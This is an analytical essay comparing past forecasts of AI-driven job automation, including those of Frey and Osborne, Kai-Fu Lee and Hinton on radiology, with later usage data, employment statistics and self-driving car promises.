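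Kai-Fu Lee placed jobs with little social contact and little need for creativity or dexterity, such as dishwashing and entry-level translation, in a "danger zone". He placed psychiatrists and home-care nurses in a "safe zone". He expected people to remain in bartending and schoolteaching while machines did more of the underlying work. He expected machines to take over tasks slowly from plumbers, construction workers and entry-level graphic designers.

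Lee correctly predicted that translators would be among the first to see their work automated, though Frey and Osborne had given that occupation only a 38% chance of automation. His similar prediction about dishwashers has so far been wrong. Automation also came quickly to graphic design. Within four years of Lee's book, anyone could type a description into a program and get a usable picture.

According to Evdaimon, Lee thought it was easier to write software that takes over service work than to build robots for non-routine manual labour, so he expected a lot of office work to be automated before a lot of manual work. This was his best insight, and it follows from Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things people find easy are hard for machines, and vice versa. The roboticist Hans Moravec noted in 1988 that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they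 could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. He reasoned that animals have been evolving to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how complicated they are, while abstract reasoning feels difficult because it evolved recently.

Lee deserves credit for building this into a popular forecast, but he didn't apply it consistently. Of the five repetitive jobs he listed for IEEE Spectrum, only telemarketing consists of talking or paperwork. The others were truck driving, dishwashing, fruit picking and assembly-line work.

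### A ranking from patents

In 2019 Michael Webb, an economist at Stanford, used patents to estimate jobs' exposure to AI, instead of relying on experts' views about which tasks are hard for machines. He assumed that patents would show what inventors were trying to automate. He took verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in O\*NET's job descriptions. The more a job's tasks overlapped with AI patents, the higher its exposure.

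Webb's method picked out manual jobs when he applied it to patents for industrial robots. When he used AI patents, it picked out skilled jobs, including clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers and optometrists. In November 2019, Mark Muro, Jacob Whiton and Robert Maxim of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, used his data in the report *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?* The report found that workers with a bachelor's degree were more than five times as exposed as workers who had only finished high school.

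Frey and Osborne had found the opposite. In their ranking, the probability of automation fell steeply as pay and education rose, and they predicted that computers would mainly replace low-skilled, low-paid workers. So by the end of 2019 there were two well-known, conflicting answers about which workers were most exposed to AI.

### What people use AI for

Language models made it possible to check these rankings, though the first attempts were also forecasts. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, 2023) estimated which tasks a language model could help people finish in half the time or less. It concluded that at least a tenth of tasks could be affected for about 80% of American workers, and at least half for about 19%.

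These are measures of exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. A worker with high exposure may lose the job, or may just finish some of it sooner. The Bulwark's *Maybe AI Isn’t Coming for Everyone’s Job After All* blurred the difference between automating work and speeding it up when it reported that the same study found AI could automate half or more of the workload in around 20% of jobs.

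Since 2025, researchers have been able to use records of what people ask AI to do. In Anthropic's first Economic Index, published in February 2025, 37.2% of conversations with its model Claude were about computing tasks, 10.3% were about arts and media, and 0.1% were about farming, fishing and forestry.

A year later, Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* (2026) combined such records with the estimates from *GPTs are GPTs* in a measure called observed exposure. A task counts if a language model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it often enough at work. It counts in full if Claude does it alone and as half if Claude helps a person do it. The measure weights each task by its share of working time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* lists the three most exposed occupations as computer programmers at 74.5%, customer service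 representatives at 70.1% and data entry workers at 67.1%. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks, dishwashers, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, had no observed exposure.

The 2023 estimates by Eloundou and her colleagues were a good guide to the kinds of task people would use AI for, but a poor one to how much of the work AI would do. Only 3% of Claude's usage was for tasks the researchers had rated as beyond a language model. In computing and mathematical jobs, however, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, while the observed figure was 33%.

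These data partly support Webb and Brookings. Anthropic found that the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more than workers with no exposure. People with graduate degrees made up 17.4% of the exposed group and 4.5% of the unexposed group. But Claude is especially popular with programmers, who are well paid, so the data probably exaggerate the difference in pay.

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found a much weaker link with pay, a correlation of only 0.13, in 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Copilot was free and had a broader range of users than Claude, and it was useful in some modestly paid jobs, such as telemarketing and customer service. The safest conclusion is that Brookings was right about education and pay when the comparison is with manual workers, but much less so within office work. The predictions about particular occupations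 held up less well. Laboratory technicians and optometrists headed Webb's list because inventors in the 2010s were patenting systems for prediction and diagnosis, and few had thought of patenting software for general-purpose writing.

### Eight occupations, then and now

Tomlinson and colleagues published scores for individual occupations, which can be compared with the 2013 ranking. Their "AI applicability score" combines how much of an occupation's work consists of activities for which people use Copilot, how often Copilot completes the task, and how often it can handle at least a moderate part of that kind of work. For interpreters and translators, the three figures were 98%, 88% and 57%. Multiplying them gives about 0.49, the highest score of any occupation. For most other occupations, the score has to be calculated one activity at a time because the figures vary between activities.

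The table shows each occupation's probability of automation according to Frey and Osborne, its place in their ranking from most to least automatable, and its Copilot score. An asterisk marks a score averaged over a wider group: motor vehicle operators, computer occupations, or art and design workers.

| Occupation | Probability in 2013 | Place among 702 | Copilot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 1 | 0.40 |
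| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | 272 | 0.13\* |
| Dishwashers | 0.77 | 279 | 0.02 |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | 410 | 0.29\* |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 438 | 0.49 |
| Graphic designers | 0.082 | 542 | 0.20\* |
| Software developers (applications) | 0.042 | 573 | 0.29\* |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | 580 | 0.45 |

Truck drivers and dishwashers ranked above every desk job in the table except telemarketing in 2013, but they rank below all the desk jobs by the Copilot score. Writers have moved from last place to second. Frey and Osborne listed developers of systems software separately at 0.13, but they belong with the other developers. The average for computer occupations probably understates the use of AI in programming, because Copilot's users were the general public, whereas programmers ranked first in Anthropic's data.

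Occupations outside the table show the same pattern. Roofers had a probability of 0.90 and now have a Copilot score of 0.009, while mathematicians had a probability of 0.047 and now score 0.39.

Frey and Osborne's ranking was more accurate than the eight chosen examples suggest. It gave data entry workers a 0.99 probability of automation, proofreaders 0.84 and technical writers 0.89, and all three jobs now have high exposure to AI by at least one of the two measures. It gave oral surgeons 0.0036, and AI can do little for them beyond helping with information. The ranking separated clerical work from medicine well, but it mostly erred by placing manual work too high and creative and language work too low.

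Only the rankings can be compared, because Frey and Osborne estimated the chance that machines could do an entire occupation, while the Copilot score measures partial help. Most writers still do work that AI can't do alone, so the estimate of 0.038 for full automation may yet prove reasonable. The idea that machines would be able to do a roofer's job well before a writer's was wrong. Frey and Osborne had in mind a period lasting until about 2033, so the verdict on roofers is strictly still open, but no robot is close to replacing them in ordinary use.

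The Copilot scores come from conversations between January and September 2024. Models have improved greatly since then, so today's scores would probably be higher for most desk jobs. The scores also measure only how useful a chatbot is, so a low score for truck drivers is not evidence about self-driving trucks.

### Why creative and language work looked safe

Frey and Osborne knew that machines were bad at handling objects, and they named it as one of their three bottlenecks. Yet it protected very few workers in their results. They published the average ratings of the occupations in each risk group, and some of them are surprising:

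| Average O\*NET rating | Low-risk occupations | High-risk occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 51 | 32 |
| Persuasion | 48 | 32 |
| Social perceptiveness | 51 | 37 |
| Manual dexterity | 22 | 36 |
| Finger dexterity | 36 | 40 |
| Cramped work space | 19 | 31 |

On average, the occupations rated safe required less dexterity than those rated at risk. These averages can't isolate the effect of dexterity, because manual jobs also tend to have low ratings for originality and persuasion. But the high automation probabilities for roofers (0.90), house painters (0.75) and carpenters (0.72) suggest that manual skill did little to lower a job's rated risk unless the job also involved new ideas or influencing people. In practice, the ranking mainly measured how creative and sociable a job was. Language models soon reduced those two barriers to automation, while dexterity, which the ranking largely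 ignored, has remained a barrier.

Frey and Osborne were wrong about creative work because they thought programmers would have to encode people's creative values. They believed a computer could produce something new fairly easily, and that the main obstacle was "stating our creative values sufficiently clearly." Nobody has done that, but developers didn't need to for language models. The models learned what a good paragraph usually looks like from an enormous amount of human writing, and people then rated their answers to improve them further.

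Frey and Osborne could have predicted this from their own argument. They had pointed out that computers no longer needed explicit rules for driving or translation, because they could learn from examples. They also suggested that algorithms might one day learn to write software from large databases of code, which is roughly what happened. But this prediction didn't affect their estimates. Software developers had high ratings for originality, so the classifier gave them a low probability of automation.

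They also had a very demanding idea of creativity. In their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne doubt that anyone could have prompted an AI to come up with Marcel Duchamp's idea of exhibiting a urinal as a work of art. They may be right, but few writers or designers are paid for work that original. Most of them produce articles, adverts, manuals and logos in familiar styles, and models had millions of examples to learn from.

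The web contains a large share of what people have written but almost no record of the physical details of manual work, such as how hard a roofer grips a tile. The consequences of mistakes also matter. Frey and Osborne point out that a person can correct or delete a bad paragraph, but nobody can reverse a fatal accident. A machine that moves around people therefore has to be much more reliable than a writing program before it is useful.

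Other forecasters made much the same mistake. They described supervised learning fairly, but assumed that its limits would be the limits of AI for decades to come. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to drive trucks long before they could write a bestseller. Lee told IEEE Spectrum that the AI of 2018 was "just a really smart pattern recognizer", and that people could conceptualise, strategise and create. By April 2023 he had changed his mind, and told Evdaimon that a marketing manager could get a picture for an advert by describing it, without a photographer.

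### Frey and Osborne's second thoughts

Frey and Osborne reconsidered their ranking in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. They acknowledged that they had expected creative and social work to remain safe unless technology advanced greatly, and that AI could now do much of both. In 2013 they had written that a computer would need a rich store of knowledge and some way of judging subtlety to make a subtle joke, and by 2023 computers had both.

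Frey and Osborne replaced their original bottlenecks to automation with a simpler rule, that AI can potentially do any task someone can do remotely. They expected work that depends on personal relationships or takes place in unpredictable settings to stay with people for longer. This rule fits the usage data much better than their original ranking, since translators, writers and telemarketers can all work from home and roofers can't. Passenger attendants and concierges are exceptions. Their Copilot scores are about 0.37, close to those of editors, because so much of their work consists of answering questions, which a chatbot can do even though it can't do physical tasks such as carrying luggage.

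Frey and Osborne's reappraisal, "Generative AI and the Future of Work", overstates how safe they had considered manual work in 2013. It says that jobs involving complex perception and manipulation are still relatively safe, "as we deemed that they were in 2013". They had rated surgeons as safe, though surgeons also had high ratings for social skills. But they had put roofers, carpenters and many other manual workers in the high-risk group.

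Frey and Osborne also made a new forecast, that language models might already be near their limit. They doubted that developers could find much more training data or would spend much more on computing power. Less than two years later, xAI trained Grok 3 with more than ten times the estimated computing power used for GPT-4. Tomlinson and colleagues consider the software that lets models act as agents a particularly important advance since 2024. But Frey and Osborne had made an exception for major breakthroughs, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers may qualify as one. Programmers were below more than 400 other occupations in the 2013 ranking but now have the highest exposure in Anthropic's data, probably in part because this kind of training has been especially useful in programming.

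## What happened to the jobs said to be most at risk

An occupation can employ more people every year even if AI does most of its tasks well. The best-known example is radiology, the branch of medicine that interprets scans, because a famous researcher predicted that it would decline by a specific date.

### Hinton's advice on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network research laid much of the groundwork for deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than humans within five years, or ten at most. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run over the edge of a cliff but hasn't looked down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning,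 were on stage with him. According to the economist Joshua Gans, who was there, nobody challenged the remark.

Hinton had good reasons for his view. Radiologists work with digital images, and hospitals hold large numbers of scans with diagnoses, which is what supervised learning needs. Progress was also quick. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Deena Mousa, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that learned from more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared over 700 radiology models, about three quarters of the medical AI devices it has cleared.

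But the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in the ten years after Hinton spoke, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiology employment will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

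The advice to stop training radiologists was therefore wrong. A radiology residency often takes five or six years, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, hardly any new radiologists would have qualified from about 2022, during a shortage.

Hinton's forecast about capability held up better. AI beat radiologists at detecting some single conditions in test images well within his five years. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had been speaking only about image analysis. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he thought he had been right about the direction but too optimistic about the speed, and that AI was making radiologists more efficient and accurate. The correction is reasonable, but it doesn't justify his advice, which made sense only if AI could take over the whole job.

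### Why better image reading did not remove the jobs

A typical approved model looks for one condition in one kind of image, so a radiologist would need dozens to cover a day's work. Mousa reports that about 60% of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which make up a minority of scans. Performance can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a hospital uses a model on its own patients and equipment, because developers often test on data from very few places. Of the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at a single hospital.

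An older kind of software, which marked suspicious areas on mammograms, had already disappointed doctors. Early trials were promising, the FDA approved the software in 1998, and by 2010 American clinicians used it for about 74% of mammograms. But when researchers analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, they found that the seven clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who could see the computer's marks found barely half of the cancers, while a group reading the same films without the marks found 68%. Many doctors apparently took the absence of a mark as a sign that the film was clear.

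Law and insurance also keep people involved in reading scans. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan's interpretation only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The FDA sets a much higher standard for software that works without a doctor, because one hidden defect could harm thousands of patients. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, and one calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

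Even if AI could read images perfectly, radiologists would still have much of their job to do. In 2012 researchers followed staff radiologists at three hospitals and found that the radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching.

The effect on jobs depends on demand. The number of radiologists a hospital needs is roughly the number of scans multiplied by the working time per scan, divided by the hours each radiologist works. If AI halved the time spent on interpretation, which is 36% of the total, and everything else took as long as before, the time per scan would fall by 18%. American radiology caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so hospitals would need 1.25 × 0.82 ≈ 1.03 times as many radiologists as in 2018. If AI did all the interpretation, they would need 1.25 × 0.64 =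 0.80 times as many. Radiologists who work remotely probably spend far more of their day on images, so they would be at greater risk.

Faster work can raise demand. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans within a year. Doctors responded by ordering more scans. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%, and Mousa writes that no radiologists lost their jobs because of the change. Ageing patients and wider insurance coverage have added to demand since then, so AI doesn't account for all of the recent growth.

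Some people doubt that the remaining obstacles are technical. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* argues against replacement but quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, as saying that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". If he is right, regulation and liability now protect many of these jobs, and if the rules change, these jobs could disappear faster than the past decade suggests.

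### Six occupations in the official figures

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes estimates for most of the other occupations in the popular forecasts. The table lists the bureau's rounded figures next to the automation probabilities from Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking.

| Occupation | Probability in 2013 | US jobs in 2018 | US jobs in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 164,000 | 82,000 (2023) | −50% |
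| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | 1.96 million | 2.24 million | +14% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | 2.97 million | 2.81 million | −5% |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | 250,000 | 121,000 | −52% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 76,000 | 75,000 | −1% |
| Software developers | 0.04 to 0.13 | 1.37 million | 1.69 million | +24% |

Telemarketing employment shrank as predicted, but mostly for reasons other than AI. It was falling fast long before companies had chatbots that could hold a conversation. People had stopped answering calls from unknown numbers, phone companies had begun to block such calls, and advertisers had moved online.

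Lee and many others expected truck driving to be among the first jobs to disappear, but driverless trucks still carry a tiny share of American freight. Drivers' median pay rose by about 32% between 2018 and 2024, while consumer prices rose by about 25%. It is too early to judge Frey and Osborne's estimate, but anyone who expected large job losses by the early 2020s was wrong.

The market for translators has declined, even though the number of jobs hardly changed. Median pay rose by only 19%, less than prices did, and the official job category also includes interpreters, whom courts and hospitals often need in the room. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in January 2024, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Lee's forecast for entry-level translation looks right about the work but, so far, wrong about the number of people who do it in the United States.

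Call centres have tried hardest to replace people with language models, with mixed results. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive said the company had focused too much on cost and would hire people again.

Programming is the one case where Frey and Osborne correctly distinguished between two similar occupations. They gave programmers, who mainly write code to other people's specifications, a much higher probability of automation than developers, who also design the software. Programming jobs have since halved, while developer jobs have grown. AI can have caused only the latest part of the decline, because programming jobs had been falling since about 2000 as companies sent the work abroad or combined it with development. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also changed its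 job categories during the period, so it now counts some programmers as developers.

These totals stop in 2024 and combine beginners with people with twenty years' experience. Payroll records are more recent and can separate the two groups.

### Young workers in the payroll records

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for early signs of AI's effects in records from ADP, which runs the payroll for companies with over 26 million American workers. Their update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), follows a fixed set of companies from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mostly using the estimates from *GPTs are GPTs*, and compared changes in employment by age since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

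There was no sign of widespread job losses in the sample. Total employment grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations now employ about 19% fewer young people than they would if youth employment had grown at the same rate in both (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation gives a shortfall of 15% for July 2025. Experienced workers in the exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall.

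The young workers' employment fell because employers hired fewer of them. The rate at which they left their employers dropped after 2022, at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Base pay changed little. The researchers also used Anthropic's records to separate occupations in which people mostly have Claude do a task from those in which they mostly work on it with Claude. Young people's employment fell where the first kind of use was common, but it had no clear link to the second kind.

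One possible reason is that beginners' knowledge comes largely from textbooks and courses, which language models have also learned from. Experienced workers have more knowledge that nobody has written down. This explanation fits the age pattern, but the researchers describe their evidence for it as only suggestive.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and timing

The most detailed criticism comes from two economists at Google, which sells AI and has an interest in the answer. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that higher interest rates were a more likely cause. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, began to raise rates in March 2022. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked that March and April, more than six months before ChatGPT was released, and then fell sharply.

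They also doubt that employers could have reacted so fast. By June 2023, almost half of the drop in young people's employment in software and customer service had already happened. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT's model to outside developers only that March, and did not release its version for large companies until August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large companies planned to use AI to produce goods or services within the next six months.

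Their third point is that a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to beginners. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or dismissals would shrink the group aged 22 to 25 by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would replace them. Older age groups would barely change, because younger colleagues would move up into them. Advertisements for junior and senior jobs had in fact fallen roughly in parallel.

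In their reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that the occupations most exposed to AI were on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. When they allowed for changes affecting each company as a whole, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they conceded that other causes probably explained at least part of the earlier drop.

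The August update compares the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while allowing for several rival explanations. Its figures cover workers aged 22 to 25 at companies in the records from 2018.

| Allowing for differences in | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
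| Share of workers with degrees | −9 |
| All three | −8 (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, although the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods. Over-hiring by technology companies during the pandemic doesn't explain the gap either, since it stays about as large excluding computer occupations and shrinks only slightly excluding technology companies. The gap also kept growing after rates had peaked, when the effect of a one-off shock in 2022 should have faded.

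Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation, because adjusting for the share of graduates halves the gap. It is unclear how to interpret this. Graduates may be doing worse for an unrelated reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is good at what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The true figure could be between the two estimates or outside them.

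The gap may also be this large only among ADP's customers, which tend to be larger companies. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by 13 points in the payroll records but by only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, of 23 and 21 points, but different gaps in education, health care and government.

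### Studies that found little effect

Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab measured how much the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, reasoning that large-scale automation should leave fewer people in vulnerable jobs. In an article for Brookings, they described the labour market as broadly stable. Fortune (2026) quotes their early-2026 conclusion that fear of AI's effects on jobs "remains largely speculative". EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in October they still found no clear link between AI use and employment.

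Yale's method could easily miss the effect the Stanford team describes. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and many of them hold jobs with little exposure to AI. A large change within this group would hardly affect the national mix of occupations. So the two teams can both be right, and they agree that job losses have not been widespread.

Evidence from Denmark is harder to reconcile with a large effect of AI. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records, which let them compare workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not. Iscenko and Curto Millet summarize the effects on pay and hours as "precise zeros" and report that adopting AI did not change how many jobs a workplace created or cut. Young Danes' employment in these occupations fell,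 but for reasons unrelated to adoption.

This is a more direct test than comparing whole occupations. But the records ended in 2024, before companies made much use of AI agents, and Danish labour law and training differ from those in the United States. The Stanford team adds that companies that adopt AI differ from others even before they adopt it, and that an employer that hasn't adopted AI may still hire less because it expects AI to improve.

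Other American studies from 2025 also found little harm to workers as a whole. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports higher earnings and little change in unemployment in exposed occupations. The Economic Innovation Group (2025), a think tank, found that the most exposed workers were the least likely to leave the labour force.

### What the data from 2026 added

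Research from the Federal Reserve's regional banks has strengthened the evidence that the problem is finding a job. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026), of the Cleveland Fed, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among young people. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs but were not losing jobs any faster. The Dallas Fed attributed the decline in young people's employment mainly to fewer people going straight into a job from outside the labour force, for instance from education, and found no increase in layoffs behind it.

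In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) of the Richmond Fed tried to measure how much of the slowdown involved occupations exposed to AI. The chance of finding a job had fallen most for people with stable work histories in those occupations. But less exposed workers accounted for about half of the decline since mid-2023, so something else was also making jobs harder to find. The researchers called AI exposure an important factor but not the dominant one.

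Figures for white-collar work are consistent with this, though they are weaker evidence. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the American economy has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would imply. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs. The estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued, and the researchers warn that interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring may explain part of the shortfall.

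Many people expected the damage to appear first among new graduates. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to compare summer 2026 with earlier summers. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment, and none relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change the result.

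This is evidence against a general crisis for graduates, but it does not directly contradict the payroll findings. A graduate who wanted to be a software developer but became a shop manager is employed according to the household survey, and in the payroll records would add to employment in a less exposed occupation. The survey also includes too few young people in each occupation to detect modest changes.

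The most likely explanation is that rising interest rates and earlier over-hiring started the decline in entry-level hiring, and that AI has since prolonged it in occupations such as software development and customer service. How much AI has contributed is still unknown.

### Lee's forecast that AI would take half of all jobs

Lee's best-known number was also about jobs, but he attached it to different claims at different times.

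| Occasion | Claim | Due |
|---|---|---|
| CNBC interview, 2017 | AI will "probably replace 50% of human jobs" | 2027, a date he gave later |
| *AI Superpowers*, 2018 | AI will be technically able to do 40–50% of American jobs | In about 15 years, so around 2033 |
| Evdaimon's summary of the book, 2023 | AI will be technically able to automate up to half of American jobs | 2040 |
| Fortune forum, 2024 | The forecast for 2027 is "uncannily accurate" | 2027 |

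Lee made a more careful claim in his book than in interviews. In the book, he wrote that a machine that can do a job may still cost too much, or customers and regulators may not accept it, and that such obstacles would make actual job losses much slower. In the interviews, he spoke of replacing jobs and gave a date about six years earlier than the book's. When Fortune's editor asked him whether the shorter timeline still held, Lee replied that people had criticised him for being too aggressive, but that generative AI had persuaded "everybody" that this was the correct pace (Ma, 2024, *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*). He cited a change in opinion about the future and did not address whether jobs were disappearing on schedule.

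AI did not replace half of US jobs. The United States has about 160 million payroll jobs, so replacing half would affect about 80 million. Even if AI caused the entire decline in white-collar employment since April 2023, that decline is less than 1% of those 80 million jobs. According to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026), employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026.

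Total employment might not reveal displacement, because people who lose their jobs to AI may find other work. Displacement on the scale Lee predicted would still cause a surge of people leaving their jobs and a rapid change in the mix of occupations. The payroll records show fewer departures than in 2022, and Yale's researchers found a stable mix. Lee meant jobs worldwide, but employment would have had to collapse almost everywhere outside the United States for his forecast to come true. The forecast runs until the end of 2027 and is almost certain to be wrong, and Lee was already wrong when he said in 2024 that it was accurate.

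The forecast in the book has held up much better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which AI systems matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks, and models have improved since. The test does not show that AI can do half of all jobs, because it consisted of well-defined assignments, whereas most jobs also involve working out what needs doing and dealing with other people, and many involve physical work. Lee's forecast of 40–50% is still unresolved. For it to come true by 2033, AI will probably have to take over a good deal of manual work as well as most office work.

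## Promised dates for self-driving cars and what was on the road

Companies named dates for automating driving, which they had not done for the other jobs said to be at risk. Between 2016 and 2019, carmakers and technology firms told investors and reporters when people would be able to hail a driverless car, and nearly all of those dates have passed.

### What the companies promised

Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have a "high-volume" self-driving car in commercial use for ride-hailing in 2021. The car would have no steering wheel or pedals and would reach Level 4, meaning it would drive itself without human help within a limited area or set of conditions. Ford planned to have about 30 self-driving test cars on the road in 2016, so it was promising to go from prototypes to large-scale production in five years. Ford's 2018 web page *Looking Further* still gave the date as 2021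 but limited the service to set areas.

A month after Ford's announcement, John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, published an essay on the future of transport. In the essay, partially reprinted as *Lyft Co-Founder*, he predicted that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years and that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major American cities by 2025. CNN Money's *Lyft's 10-year plan* (2016) reported that he expected all Lyft rides to be driverless within ten years. At the time, Lyft was still testing cars in Phoenix. Uber was already carrying passengers in self-driving cars in Pittsburgh, but with its engineers on board, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lyft president predicts a driverless future, says Tesla has it all wrong* (2016).

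Elon Musk made the two most famous promises. In October 2016 he told reporters that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive itself from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square in New York and then park. He called this a demonstration of "full autonomy" and said he felt "pretty good" about it (Business Insider, *Elon Musk*, 2016). In April 2019 he told investors that "next year for sure, we will have over a million robo taxis" (quoted in Dennin, *Tesla Autonomy Day*). He was counting cars that customers already owned or would soon buy, which Tesla would turn into taxis with a software update. He acknowledged that regulators would not approve them everywhere.

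Musk had been pushing back his dates for years, as Dennin's list of them shows. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In April 2017 he thought people would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years, and in February 2019 he expected the same thing towards the end of 2020, again nearly two years away. Tesla's own figures gave some reason for caution. In July 2016 the company estimated that worldwide regulatory approval would require about 6 billion miles of driving, and its customers were adding just over 3 million miles a day. At that rate it would have taken nearly 2,000 days, until about the start of 2022, although a growing fleet would have shortened the wait.

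General Motors (GM), which owned the self-driving company Cruise, chose an earlier date than Ford. In November 2017 it told investors it planned to launch robotaxi fleets in several dense cities in 2019, according to The Star's *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019* (2017). GM's president, Dan Ammann, was a little more careful. The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019* quotes him as saying that GM would be ready for large-scale deployment that year "if we continue on our current rate of change".

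Waymo, which had more experience than any of them, also set a target it could not reach. In March 2018 it announced that it would buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, which would begin to join its service in 2020 and could provide about a million trips a day. Jaguar was to build the cars over two years, so a more generous reading puts the whole fleet in service by 2022, though many people took the date to be 2020.

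RethinkX made the boldest forecast, predicting in 2017 that fleets of driverless electric cars would provide 95% of American passenger miles by 2030, within ten years of regulatory approval. Its forecast of a steep fall in the number of passenger vehicles depended on this shift to fleets.

| Promise | Due | On the road at that date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk (2016): a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | No such drive | Right but later than said |
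| GM (2017): robotaxi fleets in several dense cities | 2019 | Test cars, no public driverless service | Right but later than said |
| Musk (2019): over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None | Wrong |
| Waymo (2018): up to 20,000 Jaguars, about a million trips a day | 2020 | Just over 300 minivans near Phoenix | Wrong |
| Ford (2016): high-volume car with no steering wheel, in commercial use | 2021 | Test cars with a person at the wheel | Wrong |
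| Zimmer (2016): most Lyft rides in driverless cars | 2021 | A few trials with a person at the wheel | Wrong |
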